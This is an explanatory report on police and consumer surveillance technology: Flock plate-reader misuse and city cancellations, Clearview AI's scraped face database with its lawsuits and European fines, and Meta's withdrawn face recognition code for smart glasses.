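The best-known search came from the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas. In May 2025 an officer there searched more than 83,000 cameras across the country for a woman's car, including some in states where abortion is legal, and entered her abortion as the reason. After 404 Media reported the search, the sheriff said that her family feared for her safety and that his office was not trying to punish her. But records that emerged later showed that deputies had opened a death investigation over the fetus and had asked prosecutors whether they could charge her. The prosecutors said they could not.

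The software processed each of these as an ordinary search for a car. The people who approved the cameras had local crime in mind, and no council outside Johnson County got to decide whether its cameras should help find this woman. This comes close to Koops's idea of an imperceptible transformation, because the product looked the same to the councils that had bought it.

### Officers who tracked partners and colleagues

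In August 2026 the Washington Post reported that at least 50 officers had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of Flock's system and other plate readers to track people. Some had stalked girlfriends and ex-wives. A follow-up story in the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) said the Post had since confirmed more than a dozen further cases. Common Dreams reports that a database kept by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, documents over 100 cases of "romantic stalking" by police. In Lufkin, Texas, one officer faces 100 felony charges over Flock data, according to a spokesman for the governor.

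These numbers are small compared with the number of officers who use the system, and some of the cases are still accusations. The numbers also depend on how hard departments look, because those that don't audit their searches will find few offenders. Kantra (2026) reports in *Flock tightens rules on police use of its license plate cameras* that a sheriff in Georgia credited Flock's new auditing tool with exposing three of his deputies.

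A case in San Diego fits the concept of function creep better than an officer stalking his ex-wife, which nobody regards as a proper use of the system and which the officer knows is against the rules. Internal investigators in San Diego used plate readers to track a police officer and a domestic violence victim with whom he was allegedly having an inappropriate relationship. *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (NBC 7 San Diego, 2026) reports the department's response that it had used the cameras in six misconduct investigations, that it did not routinely monitor employees, and that such investigations were an authorized use. The department may have been right about its own rules, but the case is much like the European regulators' example of the receptionist and the security camera, and it also involved tracking a woman who was not an employee.

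### The case for the cameras

Police chiefs defend plate readers with examples, and some are persuasive. In December 2025, police in Providence, Rhode Island, used Flock cameras to trace the vehicle of the gunman in the Brown University shooting after a witness told them about the car. The police chief of Albany, California, has credited plate readers with helping in hit-and-run and commercial burglary cases, where a car may be the only clue.

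It is much less clear how many crimes police solve only because of the cameras. Flock published a study in 2024 concluding that its technology helped solve about 10 percent of reported crime in the United States. An academic who had overseen the work later told 404 Media that police departments' records were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis. *Procurement Power* (Hamid, 2025), an Electronic Frontier Foundation article, reports that officials in Hays County and San Marcos, Texas, asked for evidence that the cameras worked and received none. Critics have not measured the effect either. A resident told Albany's council that there was no evidence the systems reduce crime overall, but a camera could help catch many burglars without visibly changing the crime rate.

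The cameras also make mistakes. The Record's *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (2026) describes a Los Angeles inspector general's audit, which alleged that the city's police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their vehicles as stolen. A fair count of the benefits would subtract the officers' time and the risk to drivers in such stops.

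Flock has responded to the criticism by changing its product. In 2025 it disabled National Lookup for California agencies and blocked them from sharing with agencies in other states. Flock Safety (2026) told its California customers that they could no longer set up such sharing even by mistake. On August 13, 2026, about a week after the Washington Post's report, Flock announced wider changes. Semafor's *Flock tightens guardrails* reports that officers will have to attach a case number to every search, and that software will detect abnormal searches, lock out the user and alert a manager. Flock also cut its standard storage period from 30 days to seven. FOX 29's *Flock Safety to tighten surveillance rules, audit checks following backlash* (2026) reports that previously optional controls will become mandatory by January 1, 2027. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Langley said in an interview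 that company executives had earlier declined to require them.

Another change resembles purpose limitation. WHMI's *Flock Safety Instituting New Privacy Measures in Response to Backlash* quotes an example from Flock in which one city could let another search its cameras for a stolen vehicle or a violent crime but block searches related to immigration. But the system relies mainly on the purpose the officer enters. An officer who runs a search as a favor to immigration agents and cites a drug case would probably go undetected unless someone later compared the search with the case file. Security Management, a trade magazine, similarly points out that much of the whole package of changes depends on customers enforcing it.

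The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was harsher. Its lawyer Chad Marlow pointed to Flock's own statement that roughly 90 percent of searches already happen within a week of the data's collection, so the shorter storage period takes little away from police. The seven-day limit also doesn't apply to data that an officer ties to a case number. Still, requiring a case number makes casual snooping riskier, and it would have been a sensible rule from the start.

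### Counting the cancellations

American courts have not settled whether police need a warrant to search license plate records. The Institute for Justice is suing Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, over the issue. Cities can stop using the readers without waiting for a ruling by ending their contracts or letting them expire. Austin did so in July 2025, and Hamid describes this as a rejection of a national network used for immigration enforcement.

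Several groups count the local governments that have dropped Flock. The most widely quoted count is the *Flock Termination Tracker*, which Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group in Oakland, maintains with help from volunteers. By late August 2026 it listed 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021. Ninety of them did so in August alone, about four times as many as in July. The latest dated count, from the Institute for Justice (2026), listed 284 local governments as of October 22. Common Dreams (2026) cites an earlier, smaller count by a project called Ban Flock Cameras.

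| Who counted | Period | Total | What the group counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Flock Cameras | August 2021 to May 2026 | 82 | Terminated Flock contracts |
| Secure Justice | 2021 to late August 2026 | 214 | Terminations, suspensions and nonrenewals of Flock agreements |
| Institute for Justice | January 2025 to October 22, 2026 | 284 | Cancellations with any plate reader supplier, without pauses or switches to another supplier |

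Subtracting one total from another doesn't reliably show a trend, because Secure Justice includes suspensions, which a city can reverse, and the Institute leaves them out. The Institute's list also counts Newburgh, New York, in both September and October. It includes some places that cancelled before any camera went up, as well as Milwaukee County, which removed cameras only from its parks. The dates are when decisions were made, so a city can appear on the list while its cameras are still running. The contract in Richmond, Virginia, for example, lasts until July 2027.

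Still, the sharp rise in August is hard to dismiss. Secure Justice had recorded 214 cancellations, 165 of them in 2026. More than half of those 165 were in August, the month the Washington Post published its findings on police misuse.

Some places cancelled for reasons other than privacy. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, blocked state agencies from paying for Flock cameras on August 28. Plano then disabled its cameras, and Stephens County dropped its plan to install any. Florida barred plate readers from state highways three days later, after which Panama City and Live Oak cancelled. A county in Minnesota called its contract "easy money to cut". A place that cancelled because a grant ended may return when it has money again.

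A Flock spokesperson said in August, however, that new city partnerships had outpaced nonrenewals by about ten to one in 2026, and that more than 5,000 communities use the company's products. Flock did not disclose how many customers it had added. If "nonrenewals" means the 165 cancellations that Secure Justice counted, that ratio implies surprisingly fast growth during a backlash, with about 1,650 cities signed in under eight months, or about a third of the communities Flock says it serves.

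Flock may not count a customer that ends its contract early as having failed to renew. The Institute classes 21 of the 30 cancellations it listed for October as early terminations and the other nine as nonrenewals of some kind. If Flock excludes early terminations, its ratio could be accurate and still leave out most of the losses. The ratio is also an average over a year, and most of the known cancellations came at the end of that year.

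The 5,000 figure is also an unreliable base for percentages. The Institute's 284 would be a little under 6 percent of it, but they left over almost two years, and a few used other suppliers. Flock has also given different totals. The Washington Examiner's *Flock CEO outlines policy changes after uproar over ‘surveillance’ network* reports more than 6,000 municipalities and 120,000 cameras, citing the company. Counting municipalities also gives a village with two cameras the same weight as El Paso, which had 150. The number of cameras that have stopped operating would better measure how much coverage the network has lost, but none of these trackers publishes it.

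Together, the figures suggest that Flock was probably still growing in the summer of 2026 but losing customers much faster than before. It is harder to know what has happened since, though cancellations continued after the Institute's October tally. Alexandria, Virginia, switched off its cameras at the end of that month, and *Alexandria cancels Flock contract; license plate cameras go dark Friday* (Belmore, 2026) reports that the vice mayor said this was not a change of supplier. Columbia, Missouri, voted 5-2 against renewal in November, according to *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety* (Matos, 2026).

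### What happened after cities decided to leave

Plymouth, Minnesota, had trouble getting rid of its Flock cameras. In June 2026, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, and his wife, after officers had wrongly tracked them with the cameras for days over stolen plates. Feder (2026) recounts in *My City Just Banned Flock After I Was Wrongfully Stopped* that the council voted 6-1 on September 22 to cancel. Mayor Jeff Wosje, who voted against, said he was weighing residents' safety against Flock's "bad PR". The police suspended their accounts the next morning and notified the company.

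A month later the cameras were still up. The city could not take them down itself because Flock owns them. The police chief said that Flock's corporate and legal staff had not replied, and that after more than a week he had told his officers to unplug the cameras. In *My City Canceled Flock's Contract*, Feder (2026) reports that he checked two of them and found their power cords disconnected. Feder is not a neutral reporter on this subject, but the chief's account is on the record, and Flock did not answer Feder's questions.

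A council that wants Flock cameras to stop recording has to check that they are off. In Eugene, Oregon, Flock reactivated a camera that the police had ordered it to shut down, and the department learned of this from a member of the public, according to the City of Berkeley's review. *Flock cameras remained active in two cities* (2025), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, says that Cambridge, Massachusetts, ended its contract after discovering new cameras and finding that older ones were not fully off.

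Albany, California, also refused a replacement. Its Flock contract was due to expire on September 11, 2026, and the city had chosen Motorola from six bidders to replace Flock's 34 cameras with 24. On September 8, four council members voted against the new contract and one abstained. *Flock is out* (Aleksey, 2026) reports that the city had asked bidders for public dashboards and a record of transparency, and that the police chief had stressed California's strict rules. One member who voted no said that residents trusted the local police but not the companies or others who might access the data. Englewood, Colorado, also turned down cameras from Axon when it left Flock. Cities that only change supplier, as Cleveland wants to, may get better terms, but they keep the database of people's movements.

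In October, New Bedford, Massachusetts, confirmed that it would not renew its contract with Flock, according to The New Bedford Light's *New Bedford confirms it won’t renew Flock license-plate reader contract* (2026).

On November 16 the San Diego city council voted 7-0, with two members absent, to withdraw the police department's authorization to use plate readers. The San Diego Union-Tribune's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) says San Diego appears to be the largest American city to shut off its mounted network. By noon the next day every officer had lost access except two administrators who were winding the system down. Flock confirmed that week that it had disconnected its services. The council also voted 5-2 to end the streetlight camera program, and Ubicquia, the company that had supplied the 500 cameras, agreed to remove them at no charge. The council kept dozens of other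 police surveillance technologies.

San Diego had shut down a surveillance system once before. About ten years ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors that would report traffic and free parking spaces. The sustainability department had proposed them, and the police took more than a year to realize that some 3,000 of them contained cameras. Officers began using the footage in 2018, including to investigate a fatal shooting. Protests led the city to switch the system off in 2020. But three years later it had a contract for a more powerful system, Flock's plate readers. The coalition that had formed against the streetlight cameras was still there to fight the plate readers, which is probably one reason it won.

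Columbus, Ohio, may follow the same path. The city suspended its cameras in September after a police officer was accused of improperly accessing the system, and officers covered them with plastic bags. On December 2 the council president announced that the council would not take up a renewal, so the contract will expire without a vote on December 25, 2026 (Shillcock, 2026, *Columbus will not renew Flock camera contract after reported misuse by police*). In Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026), Mayor Andrew Ginther called the technology very valuable and said the city needed an independent audit, safeguards and "the right partner" before it considered plate readers again.

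Tempe, Arizona, ended its Flock contract even though city officials said that the cameras had helped solve crimes and that they had found no local misuse (Stieber, 2026, *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*).

### Shared records and a smaller network

Cancelling a contract mostly affects future surveillance. San Diego is working with Flock to erase its stored data, most of which Flock would have deleted within weeks anyway, but police will keep anything they had already taken as evidence. Copies that officers there or elsewhere saved while the system was running also remain.

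A city has little control over those copies. If a detective in another state found a car through Plymouth's cameras and put the result in a case file, Plymouth's vote did not remove it. The same is true of results from a search that a local officer ran for immigration agents. Hutto, Texas, gave this lack of control as its reason for leaving, since partner agencies that used its data were not bound by its police department's policies. Los Angeles police objected to contract terms under which Flock would own the data collected there. The department announced in July that it would not renew, though it was still negotiating in September. A city is in a better position if it settles data ownership and deletion before it signs a contract rather than when it leaves.

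Each departure also makes the shared network less useful to the agencies that stay. Suppose 5,000 agencies all let one another search their cameras. Each can search 4,999 others, for a total of about 25 million permissions. If 284 agencies leave, the remaining 4,716 have about 22 million. The network has lost under 6 percent of its members but about 11 percent of its permissions, because each departing agency removes both its cameras and its searches.

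How much a cancellation affects other agencies depends on geography. Not every agency shares with every other, and a detective in Ohio loses less when a town in Oregon leaves than when a neighboring town does. When Richmond's mayor announced that the city would not renew, he called the tool "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using it. Brian Hofer, who runs Secure Justice, expects cancellations to weaken the network in this way. If enough neighboring cities leave, the others lose part of what they were paying for and may follow. New customers would have the opposite effect, and Flock says it has many.

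Drivers can still be recorded and searched for after their city cancels its Flock contract. The city of Newburgh voted to end its contract, but the neighboring town of Newburgh still uses the cameras, so a city resident who drives into the town is added to the database again. Shops and homeowner associations in a city that has cancelled can keep their own Flock contracts. The city's police could also ask a colleague in the next town to run a search for them, as immigration agents did when they lacked their own access.

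## Clearview AI and the police search of social media photos

Clearview AI, a New York company, built its database from photos that people had already put online, whereas Flock had to put up cameras to collect its records. Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017, and few people had heard of it until The New York Times described it in January 2020. It now advertises a database of more than 60 billion images. Many come from social media, where people posted them for friends or colleagues. Police officers can search the whole database with a picture of a stranger.

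### From a posted photo to a search result

The Upper Tribunal's decision in *The Information Commissioner v Clearview AI Incorporated* (2025) reproduces the most detailed public account of the system, which Clearview's general counsel gave in evidence to a British tribunal. Automated programs scrape public web pages, copying the images they find. They also copy the page's address, any caption and, for a social media photo, the profile's name and description. Other software discards images without a face, computes a face template for each remaining face, and stores similar templates near each other to speed up searches.

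An officer who wants to identify someone uploads a picture, perhaps a still from a shop's security camera. Clearview computes a template from it and runs a one-to-many search. The officer sees up to 120 stored photos in order of similarity, each marked with a green circle for a very close likeness or an amber circle for a weaker one, but no percentage. The officer, rather than the software, decides whether a photo shows the same person, and can click through to the page it came from.

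The link to the page where a matching photo appears matters more than the photo, which only shows the same face again. The page may give a name, an employer or a list of friends. Sample results revealed people's relationship status, associates, jobs, drinking habits and arrest history. In September 2026, Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* reported that Clearview was testing a tool that uses a face match to find possible addresses, employers, aliases and associates.

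Clearview's programs do not break into private accounts, but a person can still end up in the gallery through a friend's public album or the background of a stranger's snapshot. Clearview keeps its own copy of each photo, so making a profile private later does not remove the photos already collected. Website owners can post a file asking automated programs to stay away. Clearview's own general scraper obeys these requests, but its outside contractors' scrapers do not.

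### Who searches the gallery

Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. The Austrian privacy group noyb names Walmart and Bank of America among the users. Since at least 2022, the company has sold searches only to government agencies and their contractors.

U.S. immigration agencies have signed contracts with Clearview AI. Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), signed one for $9.2 million in September 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project quotes the contract's stated use as "a broad range of investigations", including locating and apprehending suspects. Customs and Border Protection signed a $225,000 contract in February 2026, which FedScoop reports includes 15 software licenses.

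Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* reports that Congress funds the border agency's "targeting operations" in broad terms, and that specific technologies usually appear only in procurement records or internal budget papers. Congress therefore never had to decide whether border agents should search people's social media photos, which is the kind of skipped debate Koops had in mind.

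Smaller agencies use the service too. Kimery's *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs wanted six accounts for missing-person investigations. Pipitone's *BNA Police Have Used Clearview AI Facial Recognition Since 2020* found that police at Nashville's airport have used Clearview since May 2020. Mobile Fortify, the phone app immigration agents use to scan faces on the street, is a separate system. It searches the government's own databases, according to Bloomberg Government's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

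Clearview helps some investigations, including those by defense lawyers. After a fatal car crash in Florida in 2017, prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide, though he said he had been the passenger. Police body camera footage showed a passerby who had pulled him from the wreck, and Conlyn's lawyers used Clearview to identify the man. He confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case.

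### How gallery size changes the error

The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of faces in the gallery multiplied by the error rate. At the earlier example's rate of one in a million comparisons, a gallery of 10 million faces gives 10 false matches per search on average, while a Ring owner's library of 50 faces gives one in every 20,000 searches.

This calculation assumes that the person is not in the gallery, that each template in it belongs to a different person, and that the error rate is the same for every pair of faces. It also assumes that the operator uses the same threshold for both galleries and sees every match above it. Real searches depart from these assumptions; for example, siblings look alike, and blurred security footage causes more errors. In 2019 the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced far more false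 matches for Black and Asian faces than for white ones.

At the same rate, a search of 60 billion templates would produce 60,000 false matches. This figure doesn't predict Clearview's results, because its photos show far fewer than 60 billion people and it sets a strict threshold, returning nothing when no stored photo is similar enough. Clearview also scored above 99 percent on a test by the same institute. But an officer can't use that score to judge how likely a particular match is to be right, because that depends on the quality of the picture and whether the person is in the gallery.

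A bigger gallery also makes the remaining errors harder to catch, because the people wrongly matched are those who, out of a huge number of faces, look most like the suspect. A detective who compares the two photos, or a witness who picks the matched person out of a lineup, may only be confirming the resemblance that the software searched for.

### Wrongful arrests

On November 25, 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Quran Reid on a warrant from Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, where someone had bought designer purses with a stolen credit card. Reid said he had never been to Louisiana. He spent six days in jail before the sheriff's office withdrew the warrant. One of his lawyers said the office did so because of differences between Reid and the suspect, such as a mole on Reid's face.

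The New York Times reported that the sheriff's office had used Clearview. The detective's warrant application did not mention face recognition and attributed the identification to a "credible source". Ton-That, then Clearview's chief executive, said in response that a search result is only the beginning of an investigation. That is sound advice, but Clearview could not make the detective follow it. The judge who signed the warrant had no way of knowing that software had supplied the name.

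The problem extends to government photos as well as scraped ones. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours over stolen watches. The state police had used software from another vendor, DataWorks Plus, to match security footage to his old driver's license photo. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a face search or on a photo lineup that directly follows one. Such a rule works with any vendor, and it addresses the risk that a lineup can falsely confirm a mistaken match.

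A false match can also do damage without an arrest. ID Tech Wire's *Clearview AI* describes a case in which some search results showed a different man and his family. Homeland Security databases then linked those images to a man named Sant.

### The platforms' letters and the free-speech defense

Soon after the New York Times story, Facebook, Google and YouTube sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters saying that scraping photos from their sites broke their terms of service, as Sophos recounts in *Clearview AI image-scraping face recognition service hit with €20m fine in France*. Twitter, LinkedIn and Venmo did the same. Ton-That replied in a television interview that Clearview had a First Amendment right to public information and worked much like Google's search engine.

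The letters did not lead to a court order, and the platforms' legal position was uncertain. In a case the analytics firm hiQ brought against LinkedIn, a federal appeals court had ruled in 2019 that scraping public profiles probably did not break the federal computer crime law. A platform could still sue for breach of contract, but it would have to show that the scraper had accepted its terms. Clearview told the British tribunal that technical difficulty was the reason it did not copy photos from Snapchat or TikTok.

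When the ACLU sued Clearview under Illinois's biometric privacy law in 2020, the company argued that collecting and analyzing public photos was protected speech. The ACLU replied that anyone could look at the photos or republish them, but that computing a template from a face was closer to taking a fingerprint. In 2021 a judge in Chicago accepted that the First Amendment gave Clearview's work some protection, but held that Illinois could still require the company to get people's consent.

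The public-data defense has been more successful where no law deals specifically with biometric data. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago, ruled on a separate class action in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026). It noted that nobody had accused Clearview of hacking or deception, and it called the nationwide claim for unjust enrichment speculative. The defense is much weaker in Europe, where personal data remain legally protected after someone publishes them.

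### The ACLU settlement

Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. It agreed never to give most private companies and individuals in the United States access to the gallery, and not to sell access to any public body in Illinois, including the police, for five years. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out of the search results.

To keep Illinois faces out, Clearview then also blocked photos whose location data placed them in the state, and stopped computing templates from photos at web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". But by its own estimate, only about 2 percent of its photos carried location data, since social media sites usually strip it out on upload. A photo taken in Chicago and posted on Facebook would probably pass the filter.

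Because of the settlement under the Illinois law, shops such as Macy's, a former customer, can no longer search Clearview's gallery for suspected shoplifters. Police and federal agencies outside Illinois can still search it, so the settlement pushed Clearview toward government surveillance as its only market. The ban on Illinois agencies ends in May 2027.

### A settlement paid in company shares

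People in other states joined a class action against Clearview that covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the gallery. Damages under the Illinois law could have been very large, but Clearview was a start-up with little money. The mediator, a retired judge, said the company could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

The lawyers agreed instead that the class would get the value of a 23 percent stake in Clearview if the company went public or someone bought it. Alternatively, a court-appointed settlement master could sell the stake or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Class members valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, which made the stake worth $51.75 million. Split among even 100 million people, that would be about 52 cents each before legal fees.

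The settlement put no new limits on what Clearview could do. Public Citizen, a consumer rights group that represented two objectors, argued that the settlement required people to endorse the activity they had sued over, because they would gain only if Clearview prospered. All eight original class representatives had refused to agree to it, and the lawyers replaced them with four others.

A district court approved the deal in March 2025, but the Seventh Circuit overturned the approval on July 13, 2026, because nobody had negotiated on behalf of the people who would get the smallest payment. Illinois residents would get ten shares each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The Seventh Circuit did not object in principle to payment in equity or to the lack of limits on Clearview's business. It also noted that a judgment large enough to punish Clearview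 might bankrupt the company and leave the class with almost nothing. The case went back to the district court, where the parties can try again.

### The European fines

European regulators had a broader law and imposed larger penalties. The fines from France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands total roughly €100 million, according to noyb.

| Country | Year | Fine | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
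| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | No known payment |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million | Clearview appealed |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid as of September 2024 |
| France | 2022 | €20 million | Unpaid as of September 2024; a further €5.2 million in 2023 |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Clearview did not contest it; no known payment |

France's regulator, the CNIL, first ordered Clearview to stop in 2021. The CNIL's *Facial recognition 20 million euros penalty against CLEARVIEW AI* explains that people whose photos are online do not reasonably expect a company to use them for a police face recognition system. According to the CNIL's decision (2022), Clearview did not answer the investigator's report in writing. The regulator then gave the company two months to comply and set a penalty of €100,000 for each day after that. IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine against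 Clearview AI* reports that Clearview sent no proof of compliance.

The Dutch regulator reached its decision in May 2024 and announced it that September. It found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing Dutch residents' faces, did not properly inform those residents, and had ignored two people who asked to see their data. According to the Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024), the regulator treated the company's persistence after earlier sanctions as a sign of intent. It also issued four orders to end the violations, with penalties of up to €5.1 million for noncompliance. Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* reports that Clearview did not object to the decision and so lost its right to appeal.

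There is no sign that Clearview has paid any of these fines. *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024), in the Dutch trade publication Computable, reported that the French and Greek fines were unpaid. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) cited noyb as saying the company still had not paid. Meanwhile, Clearview's gallery grew from more than 20 billion images in October 2022 to the 60 billion the company advertises today.

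### The British dispute over jurisdiction

The United Kingdom is the only European country where Clearview has contested a fine. In May 2022 the Information Commissioner, the British data protection regulator, fined the company £7,552,800 and issued an enforcement notice. British clients had run 721 searches during a trial in 2019 and 2020, but Clearview had no clients or offices in the country by the time it was fined.

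The British version of the GDPR can apply to a foreign company if its processing is "related to" monitoring the behavior of people in the United Kingdom. In October 2023 a lower tribunal found that Clearview's clients monitored behavior and that its service was related to that monitoring. But the tribunal cancelled the fine because those clients were foreign police and security agencies, whose activities it considered outside the law's scope.

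The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It decided that the exclusion covers activities over which EU member states have kept control, and does not extend to a private company merely because it serves foreign governments. It also interpreted monitoring broadly. A company may be monitoring people if it automatically collects and sorts their personal data so that somebody can later profile them, even if no human is watching. The ICO welcomed the decision in *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025) and later added that Clearview had received permission to appeal.

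The Court of Appeal heard the case from October 19 to 21, 2026. According to *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), Clearview denies that it monitors behavior or that its work is related to monitoring by its clients. It also argues that services to foreign states fall outside the law. Privacy International, a campaign group taking part in the case, replied that only states can claim the protection owed to states.

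Clearview also argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). This may be because it cannot reliably tell which faces belong to British residents, since so few of its photos carry a location. Even if Clearview loses, a lower tribunal must still decide whether it broke the law and whether the fine should stand.

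### Why the rules did not reach Clearview

Under purpose limitation, a social network that sold its users' photos to the police for face searches would have to justify the change in purpose. Clearview took the photos without the networks' agreement, and although this changed what the photos were used for, Clearview's own purpose was face searches from the start. This may be why the summary of the Dutch case in the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* lists violations concerning legal basis, biometric data and transparency, but not purpose limitation.

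Those other rules were enough to make the gallery illegal in Europe, and the EU's AI Act has since banned building one by untargeted scraping. But the rules were hard to enforce against Clearview. A regulator can normally seize money from a local bank account or threaten a company with the loss of local customers. Claims Journal's *Clearview AI Fined $33.7M by Dutch Data Protection Watchdog* (2024) quotes Clearview as saying, in response to the Dutch fine, that it had no place of business or customers in the EU and was not subject to the GDPR. The regulators maintained that the GDPR applied, but Clearview's absence from the EU left them with nothing to seize, and American courts generally do not collect fines for foreign governments.

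Clearview does respond to laws in places where it has more to lose. The Seventh Circuit noted that when new biometric privacy laws required it, the company had extended its opt-out program to states such as California and Virginia, or stopped doing business in a state.

European authorities can pursue Clearview's managers, who may want to travel. Tech Monitor reported that the Dutch regulator was looking into holding the company's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, which has criminal penalties for some data protection violations and could use EU-wide procedures against the executives.

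Regulators can also act against local users. The Dutch regulator warned that using Clearview's services was illegal. Sweden's regulator had already fined the national police 2.5 million kronor in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorization. Such actions give European police a reason to avoid the service, but American agents can still use it to search for European faces.

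## Meta smart glasses and face recognition of strangers

Clearview sells its searches only to governments, but camera glasses could let anyone identify a stranger on the street. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, sells such glasses under the Ray-Ban and Oakley brands. They look much like ordinary eyewear, and people use them to take photos and videos, make calls and ask an AI assistant questions. Meta's manufacturing partner, EssilorLuxottica, reported selling more than 7 million pairs in 2025 (Collins, 2026, *Your Glasses Shouldn't Be Able to Dox Me*).

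In early 2026, Meta added much of a face recognition system called NameTag to the phone app for its smart glasses but did not switch it on. WIRED reported on the code in June, and Meta removed it. People were therefore able to argue about the feature before it affected anyone on the street.

### Facebook's first face recognition system

In 2010, Facebook began suggesting names for the faces in users' photos, which required a gallery of users' face templates. In November 2021, days after renaming itself Meta, the company announced that it would shut the system down and delete more than a billion people's templates. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had face recognition turned on. Meta cited growing public concern and the lack of clear rules from regulators. A federal judge had approved the $650 million Illinois settlement earlier that year.

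Meta could still bring back face recognition after the shutdown. It kept the photos, and it said in the same announcement that the technology could be especially valuable when it ran privately on a person's own device. The shutdown also meant that Facebook's automatic photo descriptions for blind users stopped naming the people in the photos.

### I-XRAY

In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built I-XRAY, which combined Meta's glasses with public databases and another company's face search engine, PimEyes, marketed as a way to find photos of yourself. According to Collins, they identified strangers in public and found their workplaces, relatives and home addresses. They approached several of these people and confirmed the details in conversation, without saying how they had got them. They did not publish their code.

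Meta had supplied only the camera, so keeping face recognition out of its own software would not prevent another I-XRAY. The students could have used a phone, although a stranger is more likely to notice someone pointing a phone at them. But few wearers would go to the trouble of building such a system, and a feature built into the app would take no more skill than taking a photo.

### NameTag in the app

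On February 13, 2026, the New York Times reported, based on internal documents, that Meta was developing face recognition for its smart glasses and might launch it that year. *Meta reportedly wants to add face recognition to smart glasses* (Roth, 2026) quotes a May 2025 memo that proposed launching in a "dynamic political environment", when the groups most likely to attack the plan would be busy with other concerns. Kaspersky's *Meta vs. privacy* describes two possible versions, one that would recognize only the wearer's contacts on Meta's services and one that could identify anyone with a public Instagram or Facebook profile. Meta responded that it offered no such product and would take "a very thoughtful approach" before releasing one.

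The Electronic Privacy Information Center wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and state enforcers the same day, asking them to keep the feature off the market (EPIC, 2026). In April, 75 organizations led by the ACLU and two of its state affiliates called on Meta to abandon the feature, according to the news site virtual.reality.news.

By then the app already contained much of the system. Horne (2026), in *Meta’s smart glasses face-recognition plans may be further along than you realize*, summarizes what WIRED reported on June 4: core components had been in the Meta AI app, which people had downloaded more than 50 million times, since January. Meta designed them to work roughly like this:

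1. The glasses capture a picture, and the app on the phone receives it.
2. One AI model finds a face in the picture and another crops it.
3. A third model turns the cropped face into a template.
4. The app compares that template with others stored on the phone. If it finds a match, it shows a "Person recognized" alert.
5. If it finds no match, it stores the cropped face and its template on the phone for later processing.

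A version of the app from May appeared to rename the feature "Connections", with text inviting users to remember people they had met.

Meta's spokesperson Ryan Daniels said the code was only evidence that the company was exploring such features, that nothing had shipped to consumers, and that Meta was not building a central face database. Andy Stone, its vice president of communications, said Meta could not explain how the system would work because "the feature does not exist". The dispute was partly about wording, because Meta had put the models on people's phones but nobody could use them.

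The next day's version of the app no longer had the recognition software, the alert or the folder for unidentified faces. WIRED found only fragments, including a menu label and a dormant link to a recognized person's profile. The following Monday, Stone called the feature purely exploratory, as Ars Technica's *One day after discovery, Meta pulls facial recognition code from its smart* (2026) reports.

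*VICTORY*, by Quintin and Alajaji of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), credited public outcry for the removal of the facial recognition code. Meta denied that the timing had anything to do with WIRED's article, according to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026). A day is very little time to remove several components from an app and release it, so Meta may have started when WIRED sent it ten questions before publication. Meta declined to answer the questions, which included whether it had already created the face profiles and whether strangers' data would ever go to its servers.

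### Matching faces on the phone

Meta's promise not to build a central face database addresses a real concern. If face templates stay on wearers' phones, hackers cannot steal them all from Meta, and the police cannot get them from the company with a single warrant.

On-device processing also limits the size of the gallery. If a template takes up 500 bytes, the templates of a thousand acquaintances would fill half a megabyte, but those of a billion people with public profiles would fill 500 gigabytes, more than most phones can store. The broader version of NameTag would probably have needed Meta's servers, or a selection of profiles for each phone. A small gallery also keeps false matches rare.

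None of this does much to protect the bystander. The software has to compute a template from her face before it can tell whether the wearer knows her. NameTag would then have kept the faces it failed to recognize, so the face data of a woman who sat opposite a wearer on a train might have stayed on his phone indefinitely. She would have received no notice, and asking Meta to delete her data would not have helped if only the wearer had it. Storing the data on his phone would be especially dangerous if he were stalking her.

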